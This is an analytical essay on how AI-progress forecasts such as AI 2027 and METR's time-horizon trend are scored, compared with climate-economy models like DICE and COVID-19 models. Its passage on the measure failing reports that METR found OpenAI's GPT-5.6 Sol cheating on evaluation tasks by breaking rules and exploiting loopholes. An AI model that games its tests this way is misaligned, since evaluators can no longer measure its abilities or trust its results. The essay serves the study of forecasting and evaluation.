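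Intermediate predictions can be tested sooner. A doubling time of 5 months implies a horizon of about 16 hours after a year, and one of 10 months implies about 7 hours. METR's margin of error is often a factor of 2 in each direction, so it would be hard to tell these apart from a single measurement. After two years the figures are 84 and 16 hours, which are far enough apart to distinguish. But such measurements test only the doubling time, and the threshold remains untested until AI starts replacing programmers.

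Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But a forecaster can have long timelines because they think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI's analyst considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose staff expect longer timelines. Two forecasters who differ in this way could predict the same scores for years without learning who was right about when human-level AI will arrive.

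A distant prediction is also hard to learn from if no earlier predictions accompany it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, gives it about a 6% chance of coming true, and wishes the company had also predicted what would happen before then. If the date passes without AGI, observers will know that the prediction was wrong but not which assumption failed.

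### Running models on the past

Modellers can test a model against the past by running it backwards. titotal did this with AI 2027's formula for how much AI speeds up research, using Jurkovic's inputs. The formula gave a speed-up of about 1.1x in 2025 and about 0.6x in 2022. titotal took this to mean that AI progress had become 66% faster, though the rounded figures would give 83%. Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster in 2022–2024 than it would have been without them.

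The forecasters set the formula's value for 2025 but not for the period before AI helped with research, when it should be 1x. titotal calculated that a curve passing through 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025 would reach only 1.17x at the superhuman coder milestone, where Jurkovic expected 5.5x. This test relied only on two things the forecasters already believed. The later correction removes the conflict by letting only the part of the speed-up above 1x grow. However far back the corrected formula runs, the speed-up never falls below 1x, so the formula implies a gain of at most 10% by 2025.

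Kwa would have liked to backtest his model on data from before 2026, but he thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main effect he models. With his middle inputs, AI that can do 10% of research tasks raises research output by only about 2%. Nobody could detect so small an effect in the record of software progress, which is very uncertain. A backtest could still check how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not the feedback from automation. The first strong evidence about that feedback was METR's estimate of November 2026.

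### New data in old models

Forecasters can also rerun an old model with newer inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, this moved the forecast from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The rerun shows that his original inputs implied progress that was too slow, but it doesn't confirm his equations, because the new date hasn't arrived yet.

METR's seven-month doubling time has been tested more directly, and by May 2026 leading systems had horizons about three times as long as it implied. A faster estimate has held up better. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's staff noted in their original report that the doubling time might have dropped to 3–5 months in 2024, but only six data points supported this.

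Part of the acceleration may come from changes in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times before and after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, from 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, but the recent figure fell by a fifth, to the edge of its original margin of error of 129 to 211 days. The calculation error that METR corrected two months later had also exaggerated growth, because it tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones.

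### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the most detailed scoring of a live forecast in this field. The forecasters estimated a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. If the scenario has a quantity reaching some level in six months and it actually takes ten, the pace is 0.6x.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
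| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecasters averaged the results by category and found that progress had run at 58–66% of the predicted pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%. The mean across the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule and which the forecasters thought deserved less weight. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

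The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve the measurements are compared with. Measured horizons grew at 1.04x the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66x the pace of the curve in the wrongly drawn graph that most readers had seen. Even the 1.04x result doesn't support superexponential growth over exponential growth, because with AI 2027's inputs the two curves are less than 20% apart after a year.

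The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the scenario's most important quantity and that the 65% mostly reflected other quantities. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as predicted but from a lower starting point. Suppose forecasters estimate uplift at 1.3x and predict 1.6x a year later, but then learn that it was really 1.05x at the start, and it grows to 1.35x. Uplift has grown by as much as they predicted, but measured from their original estimate of 1.3x, it has risen by only a sixth of the predicted increase.

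AI 2027 came out before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. That suggests a delay of most of a year, which is a real error but much less serious than progress at a sixth of the expected speed.

Later events also favour Kokotajlo's reading. AI 2027 has uplift reaching 1.9x by the end of 2026, and METR's November estimate implied a speed-up of about 1.7x due to AI. If the two figures measure the same thing, uplift was close to schedule by November, although it had received the worst grade in February. But Tadepalli's objection applies here too, because more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration.

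In August 2026, the forecasters regraded the scenario and put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, up from 65%. Some of the rise reflects real events, since AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario. But the forecasters had also changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, split uplift into separate public and internal figures, and left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but they included SWE-bench, one of the clearest misses, so the rise partly reflects an easier list.

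The forecasters also found misses in the August grading. The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, although they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. They also doubted that real AI companies were as secure as those in the scenario, since the real companies could not yet protect themselves against current AI agents.

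The forecasters calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates assume the rest of the scenario happens at the same relative speed. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 contains two stories, fairly normal progress until early 2027 and an explosion afterwards, and that the first doesn't imply the second. This is the main limit of the grading, because a forecaster who expects AI to remain a useful tool could have predicted most of the same events up to mid-2026.

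### Who did the grading

The forecasters had an interest in a good grade, but several of their choices in February lowered it. They preferred the average that gave 65% to those that gave 75% and 84%, and they scored uplift from a starting point they no longer believed. They also published a spreadsheet of the numerical predictions and results so outsiders could check them.

The forecasters' verdict that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace is harder to check. Some predictions were easy to get right, and the forecasters admit that one, about written rules for AI behaviour, was already true when they published it. Others use words such as "increasingly" without giving a number. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that there is no equivalent of a benchmark score for whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended.

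A forecast's grade is also more informative when compared with those of other forecasts. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would be 88% by the end of the year, and it was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. A forecaster who registered her predictions in December 2024 and scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. AI 2027's error on SWE-bench was therefore common, and its revenue forecast was unusually good, though its forecasters were writing in April 2025, after part of the year had passed.

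Outsiders, some more independent than others, have also checked the predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found progress "roughly one month behind" the scenario. The predictions for August were made only about four months ahead, so taking five months to fulfil them means progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027 tracker* (2026) covers 53 predictions. Its creator, who works on AI adoption and has no connection to the forecasters, uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves each grade change.

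| Grade in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The creator counts 51% of the predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the last two rows raises the figure to 87%. The grades aren't fully independent, because the creator adjusts some of them to match the AI Futures Project's own. Predictions about capabilities tend to be late, while those about security and government tend to be early.

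FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who worked on the original timelines forecast but had expected slower progress. They found many parallels between the scenario and real events and moved their median for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, but acknowledged that they could not measure how accurate a story is. One difficulty is that the same event can be matched to different parts of the story. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch matched this to a passage set in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. The tracker's creator matched it to an AI system that appears in early 2027 and called it about a year early.

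These outside checks end in spring 2026, so the 70–90% figure rests on the forecasters' own judgment. An independent grader could improve on that figure by setting the list of predictions, their weights and the rules for ambiguous cases before looking at the results.

### When the measure fails first

A forecast can become impossible to score if the measurement becomes unreliable before the predicted date. This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system cheated, by breaking rules or exploiting loopholes in the tasks, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. R&D World reported that the measured 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. The last column of the table gives the resulting forecast for a threshold of 400 hours and a doubling time of 5 months.

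| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 26 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 12 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Under 3 |

Under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The margin of error for the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which includes both a horizon close to Opus 4.6's and one far beyond the 400-hour threshold. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The measurement also depended on OpenAI, which gave METR access to the system and whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

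The shortage of long tasks is an older problem. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the measured horizons of leading systems depended heavily on just 14 tasks. If a system's true success rate on 14 tasks is 50%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 13 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because its failure on every task lasting two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

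As AI systems improve, fewer tasks remain that they can't do, and those tasks are needed to find the systems' limits. METR also warns on its tracking page that it may skip some releases, which leaves gaps in the trend. Both problems affect one of AI 2027's most useful predictions. In a typical run of its timelines model, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Since the 50% horizon is usually five times as long, it would be 600 hours, nearly 40 times what METR could reliably measure in May. Grading the prediction with METR's newer, longer tasks will mean comparing a prediction about the old tasks with results on different ones.

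## Climate-economy models and COVID-19 models as precedents

Economists and epidemiologists built simulations long before AI forecasters did, and governments have used those simulations to help make major decisions. Climate economists project a century ahead and can hardly ever check the result. Epidemiologists could check their COVID-19 forecasts within weeks, but their warnings could change the outcome.

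### How DICE joins the economy to the climate

An integrated assessment model combines economics and climate science in one calculation. (Epoch AI's GATE applies the same design to AI.) The most widely used is DICE, which William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe a version that repeats five steps for every five-year period:

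1. Capital, labour and productivity determine the world's output.
2. Output produces emissions, minus the share that climate policy removes.
3. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet. Each doubling of its concentration eventually adds about 3°C.
4. Warming destroys part of the output.
5. People divide the rest between consumption, investment and cutting emissions, which sets the starting point for the next period.

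The formula for the fourth step is called the damage function:

share of output lost = 3.1% × (warming / 3°C)²

At 4.5°C the loss is therefore 7.0%. A user can fix the climate policy in advance or let the program search for the policy that makes people best off over time. Under the policies of 2023, warming reaches 3.6°C by 2100 and costs 4.4% of output a year, compared with 2.6°C and 2.3% under the best policy.

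The model's most important output is the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle, a modeller adds one tonne to a single year's emissions, reruns the model, and adds up the lost consumption in all later years, giving less weight to later losses. Governments use the figure to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost.

### The discount rate and the damage function

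| Assumption | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, current policies | $66 |
| Discount rate of 5% | $32 |
| Discount rate of 4% | $49 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $87 |
| Discount rate of 2% | $176 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $485 |
| Losses of 9% of output at 3°C, instead of 3.1% | $124 |

The discount rate determines how much less a loss counts the later it comes. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $370 today at 1%, $52 at 3% and $7.60 at 5%. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long, much of the harm comes late, and the social cost of carbon at 1% is 15 times the cost at 5%. DICE's standard rate starts at 4.5% and declines over time. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people today should care about later generations, which more climate data can't settle.

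The damage function has a smaller but still large effect. Roughly tripling the damage from a given amount of warming about doubles the social cost of carbon. These choices can also reverse the policy conclusion. With the standard settings, the costs of keeping warming below 2°C exceed the benefits, but the target is worthwhile with a discount rate of 2% or with the higher damages.

The standard figure of 3.1% is the sum of three parts. A survey of published studies supplies 1.6 percentage points, and a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of ice sheets, adds 1 point. Barrage and Nordhaus add the other 0.5 points by judgment, for harms that the studies leave out.

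The square in the formula is another assumption. If the loss grew with the fourth power of warming instead, it would still be 3.1% at 3°C. At 2°C it would be 0.6% rather than 1.4%, which would be hard to tell apart in economic data, but at 6°C it would be 50% rather than 12%. AI forecasters have the same problem with growth curves that are similar over past data but diverge later. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their formula is not well suited to warming above 4°C, where there is very little evidence.

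### The charge of false knowledge

The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called climate-economy models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers arbitrarily choose inputs, such as the discount rate, that have huge effects on the results. He also argued that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that the models cannot be used to assess the possibility of a catastrophe, which he considers the most important part of the social cost of carbon. In a follow-up, Pindyck wrote that "close to useless" had been generous, because the models give people an illusory sense of precision.

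He also explained why Monte Carlo simulation doesn't help. Giving each input a distribution would work if the inputs were the only unknowns, but he says "we don't even know the correct equations to which those parameters apply" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018). He would rather see a simple test of a few important inputs, which readers can follow. AI modellers face the same objection. The AI Futures Project's five-year revision in December 2025 is good evidence for it, because the revision came mostly from changes to the model and not from new data.

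Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, mainly criticizes the models for omitting the worst risks, such as mass migration and conflict, which he thinks makes severe warming look affordable. Barrage and Nordhaus partly agree. They added the half point because the studies behind their damage estimate generally omit extreme events, biodiversity loss and social unrest.

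DICE's treatment of growth has a similar effect. Warming takes a share of each period's output, but productivity keeps growing at a rate the modeller sets in advance. If warming instead cut annual growth from 2% to 1.5% for 80 years, output at the end would be 32% lower, about seven times the loss DICE shows for 2100.

Barrage and Nordhaus reply that nobody should expect a model to replicate the world exactly, and that a small model can show a trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly than a large one. They also point out that several recent models give similar social costs of CO2 once they use the same discount rate. In 2022, when the US government was using $51 a tonne, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimated $185 with a newer model, GIVE, and a 2% discount rate. DICE gives $176 at the same rate, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's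 draft estimates from 2022 were also close to DICE's.

This agreement answers part of Pindyck's charge, since models with arbitrary damage functions would be unlikely to agree so well unless their builders had relied on the same studies. It doesn't answer his point about the discount rate, which is the dispute that matters most. The published 90% interval for GIVE's estimate is wide, from $44 to $413, but it leaves out that dispute. DICE's figure at a 1% discount rate is $485, which is above the interval.

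The estimates have also risen as the models improved. In the new version of DICE, damage at any given temperature is almost twice what it was in the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus also replaced the equations for how oceans and forests absorb carbon. The old equations assumed that the share absorbed was the same however much people emitted. In more detailed models, 30% of a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. Even the new equations handle very large releases poorly, so DICE is least reliable for the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman.

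### A retraction over one country's data

Economists can try to estimate climate damages from data instead of relying on judgment. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published one such attempt in *Nature*. They used four decades of records from about 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, then projected the effects forward. In their central projection, warming would leave world output 62% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be.

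The result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that the country's economic data for 1995–1999 had skewed the estimates, and that leaving Uzbekistan out cut the loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. The three researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. They corrected the data, changed their method and published a revised analysis in August 2025. *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December. They plan to submit a new version for review, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

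The forecast for the middle of the century changed much less. The estimated damage widened from 11–29% of output to 6–31%, according to the retraction note as quoted by Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative blog. The probability that high and low emissions would lead to clearly different damage by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. The authors' corrected version still projects substantial damage by mid-century, though with more uncertainty, and reviewers have yet to approve it.

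The original range of 11–29% did not allow for bad data from one country, because the researchers did not know the data were bad. Recalculating with each country left out in turn, much as METR did with its public tasks, takes little effort and would show before publication whether the estimate depends heavily on one country. The critiques of the climate paper appeared 16 months after it was published, when central banks were already using its estimates, as Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) describes.

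### Imperial College's scenarios

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), whose projections influenced the British government's response to COVID-19. The team adapted a simulation it had built for influenza, which places simulated people in households, schools and workplaces and tracks who infects whom. The team assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 other people on average and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

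| Response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Three months of isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing older people | About 250,000 |
| Isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone, whenever intensive-care cases are high | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700 to 39,000 |

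The last two rows cover two years. Their ranges depend on how many new intensive-care cases in a week trigger the distancing and closures. In the last row, distancing is in force more than 70% of the time.

These figures are conditional projections, which describe what would happen if people took a particular course. An unconditional forecast of what will happen also needs a probability for each course. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance to no measures, 30% to the three-month policy and 60% to the strictest policy, which had a projected 24,000 deaths. The weighted average would have been about 140,000 deaths, which matches none of the scenarios.

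The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that Britain would do nothing in response to the epidemic. Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely when they published it, and they expected many people to become more careful even without government orders. Britain did respond, so comparing the projection with the actual death toll does not test the model, because a conditional projection can be tested only if its condition comes true, or nearly so.

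Projections for the same condition can at least be compared with each other. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* summarises a separate model that projected 350,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if nobody took measures. The gap between 350,000 and 510,000 gives some idea of how much the result depends on the modeller, but doesn't show which projection was more accurate.

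The AI Futures Project's dates that assume full-speed AI development are also conditional projections. If governments halted large training runs, later events would not show whether those dates were right.

### Why behaviour matters so much

A small change in behaviour has a large effect because infections multiply. If each case infects 2.4 others, one case leads to about 6,300 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If people cut their contacts by a quarter, each case infects 1.8 others and the tenth round has about 360 new cases. At Imperial's estimate of 6.5 days a round, this eighteenfold difference develops in about two months. If people cut their contacts by more than 58%, each case infects fewer than one other person and the epidemic shrinks.

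People also change their behaviour as infections rise. Park, Kim and Lee (2021) modelled this in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, and even a fairly weak response delayed the peak by up to 50%. A published forecast can add to this effect, since people who read that hospitals will overflow may stay at home. If they do, the forecast will look exaggerated. AI forecasts could have similar effects in either direction. A forecast of early superintelligence might persuade one government to slow development and another to spend more on it.

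### Testing Imperial's code

Researchers outside Imperial later tested the simulation against recorded deaths. They ran CovidSim, the simulation's updated code, with the set of measures closest to what Britain had done.

CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which have no role in a COVID-19 simulation. Researchers examined 60 of the inputs with advice from the Imperial team and identified 19 that clearly affected the results. They gave each of the 19 a range in which every value was equally likely, and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

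The first scenario used the settings for which Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The average death toll across the runs was nearly twice that of a single run with the original inputs, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high. The inputs typically varied by about 20% of their averages, but the death toll varied by 61%, so the simulation tripled the uncertainty. In the second scenario, which had a more infectious virus and looser triggers for closures, the simulation doubled the uncertainty.

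Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much distancing reduces people's contacts, and how long cases wait before isolating. The last two depend on behaviour.

Even these wide ranges did not match events. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, and Britain's recorded deaths were higher than the first scenario could explain. The second came closer but still fitted badly. The researchers varied 19 inputs but held others fixed, including the average number of people each early case infects. They concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. A Monte Carlo analysis can therefore cover the uncertainty in many inputs and still be wrong because the error lies outside them.

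The test has limits, because Ferguson and colleagues never claimed that their settings would reproduce the following months, and their main conclusion, that only a combination of strict measures would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, did not depend on an exact death toll. A good match would also have proved little. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) found that several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients but very different numbers of people infected or immune, and a government planning to reopen schools needs to know how many are immune.

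### A fitted curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, at first took a much simpler approach. Its early model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths rather than simulating infections, and used places where the epidemic had already peaked as a guide to the curve's shape.

The choice of curve determined much of the forecast. A bell curve is symmetric, so deaths fall as quickly as they rose, and the total is always twice the number of deaths by the peak. If 30,000 people have died by then, the curve gives a total of 60,000, but if deaths fall half as fast as they rose, the total will be 90,000. The curve also has only one peak, so it can't produce a second wave, even if people go back to their old habits. IHME later replaced the curve with a model that simulates infection.

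### Scoring forecasts every week

The later IHME model was one of many in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up in April 2020. Teams submitted forecasts each week in a common format, and the Hub combined them into a single forecast called an ensemble. By May 2022 the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

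The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which were supposed to allow for changes in policy and behaviour, but most models still assumed a particular course of events. The Hub could score them anyway, because the teams had agreed to predict what would actually happen. If a team wrongly assumed that people would keep their distance, its score got worse.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Their measure rewards narrow intervals but penalises those that miss. For a 95% interval the calculation is:

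score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Lower scores are better. If 130 people die in a week, a forecast of 80 to 120 scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, while a forecast of 50 to 150 scores 100. A forecast of 0 to 1,000 also contains the result but scores 1,000. The full measure averages over several intervals and includes the error of the median.

The comparison also included a simple baseline, which predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's and based its range on past weekly changes. The table shows each model's error divided by the baseline's, adjusted for how hard the model's predictions were to make.

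| Model | Relative error | How often its 95% intervals contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst single model | 3.17 | 87% |

Besides the ensemble, 17 models beat the baseline and 9 did not. Expert effort therefore did not guarantee better forecasts than a rule anyone could apply. Many models were overconfident. For half of the 28 models, the 95% intervals contained the result less than 80% of the time. Only three models' intervals contained it more often than the baseline's.

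The ensemble was only very slightly more accurate than the best single model, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble was rarely the most accurate for any particular prediction. It was the most accurate overall because it was seldom far wrong, and it ranked in the better half of the models for more than three-quarters of its predictions. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Averaging works less well if the models make the same errors, as AI timelines models probably do.

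Accuracy fell quickly as the forecast horizon grew. For teams that forecast further ahead, the error was about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times those at one week, mainly because they underestimated how much deaths could rise. The baseline's accuracy fell even faster, so the models compared better with it at four weeks, when 19 beat it, than at one week, when 11 did.

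The COVID-19 models were least reliable when the trend changed. They generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. A model that extends the recent trend can thus score well on average but fail when hospitals most need a warning. The equivalent for AI would be failing at the start of a rapid takeoff.

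### Forecasts with few outcomes

Researchers could learn all this about epidemic models because they could repeatedly compare predictions with outcomes. The evaluation covered more than 550,000 predictions. A team that was overconfident in May 2020 could find out within weeks and widen its ranges, and a health official could see which models had done well so far.

Climate economists can check parts of their models in this way, since scientists measure emissions and temperatures every year. They can't observe damages directly, because these are the difference between the actual economy and a hypothetical one without warming. The social cost of carbon is a sum of such differences over centuries, discounted at a rate that no observation could prove right.

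AI forecasters can check their predictions more often than climate-economy modelers but less often than COVID-19 modelers. New data on benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons arrive often enough to score forecasts of them, and a group could copy the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by collecting quarterly forecasts in a common format and comparing them with a simple extension of the trend. But those scores would show only who is good at predicting the next quarter. Nobody can build a similar track record for predicting the first superhuman AI researcher, because that can happen only once.

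## Whether explicit models improve judgment

Forecasters can't build a track record on the AI milestones that matter most, so the case for using models has to rest on other evidence. A model might make a forecast more accurate, make its reasoning easier to check, or lead to better decisions, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, outsiders could inspect AI 2027's code, and they found a mistake that had made its dates too early.

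*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* points out that decision aids in general assume that conclusions assembled from separate judgments are more valid than those reached directly. Psychologists have tested this assumption on quantities whose true values they could look up.

### Breaking a problem into parts

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some people, chosen at random, guessed each quantity directly, while the others estimated components that multiply to give the answer. The last two columns of the table show by what factor the typical estimate was too high or too low, so 1 means exactly right.

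| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
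| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. It worsened estimates of three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about fourfold.

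They found the same pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six very large quantities on which people's guesses varied widely, decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people broadly agreed, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3. The new experiment is the better test because in the reanalysis they grouped the problems after the data had been collected.

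Decomposition works if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. Multiplying two components that are each 20% too high makes the answer 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the first condition, since people disagreed about each component as much as they did about the answer. One component was the US population, which the typical person got wrong by a factor of two.

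Breaking an estimate into parts looks likely to help with some AI quantities. Few people have any feel for 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, the scale of Cotra's estimates for training transformative AI. The case seems weaker for a date, because the toy model's answer is a two-digit number of months and one of its components is a threshold so uncertain that it can move the date by more than a year. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking whether people agree more about the whole than about the parts, and using direct estimates if they do. AI forecasters could easily check this by collecting direct guesses at the date before anyone builds a model.

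Monte Carlo modellers combine distributions instead of single numbers, and the experiment closest to their work is less encouraging. In *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), people gave five percentiles either for an unknown quantity or for each of its components. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or the calibration of the ranges, but direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. The results were no better when people chose their own components, as AI modellers do.

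Breaking a problem down may at least make people less confident. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who used components expected 33% and achieved 9%. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) found that people can learn to build useful decompositions, but that wrong facts in the components can seriously bias the result.

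### Formulas, simple methods and human adjustments

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas on predictions about health and behaviour, such as diagnoses. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies, while the experts clearly won in 6–16%.

Researchers can fit a diagnostic formula to hundreds of earlier patients whose outcomes are known. Kwa's timelines model has no earlier cases to fit, so it is closer to expert judgment with consistent arithmetic than to the formulas in these studies. Consistency has some value, but the formulas' 10% advantage may not carry over to Kwa's model.

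The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, and it credits early forecasters who extrapolated computing power. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. Neither date has arrived, so the group is in effect praising these forecasts for resembling its own. Moravec, another of its examples, moved his date from 2010 to 2040. Kokotajlo gives a counterexample in his own scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote almost entirely from intuition and considers fairly accurate.

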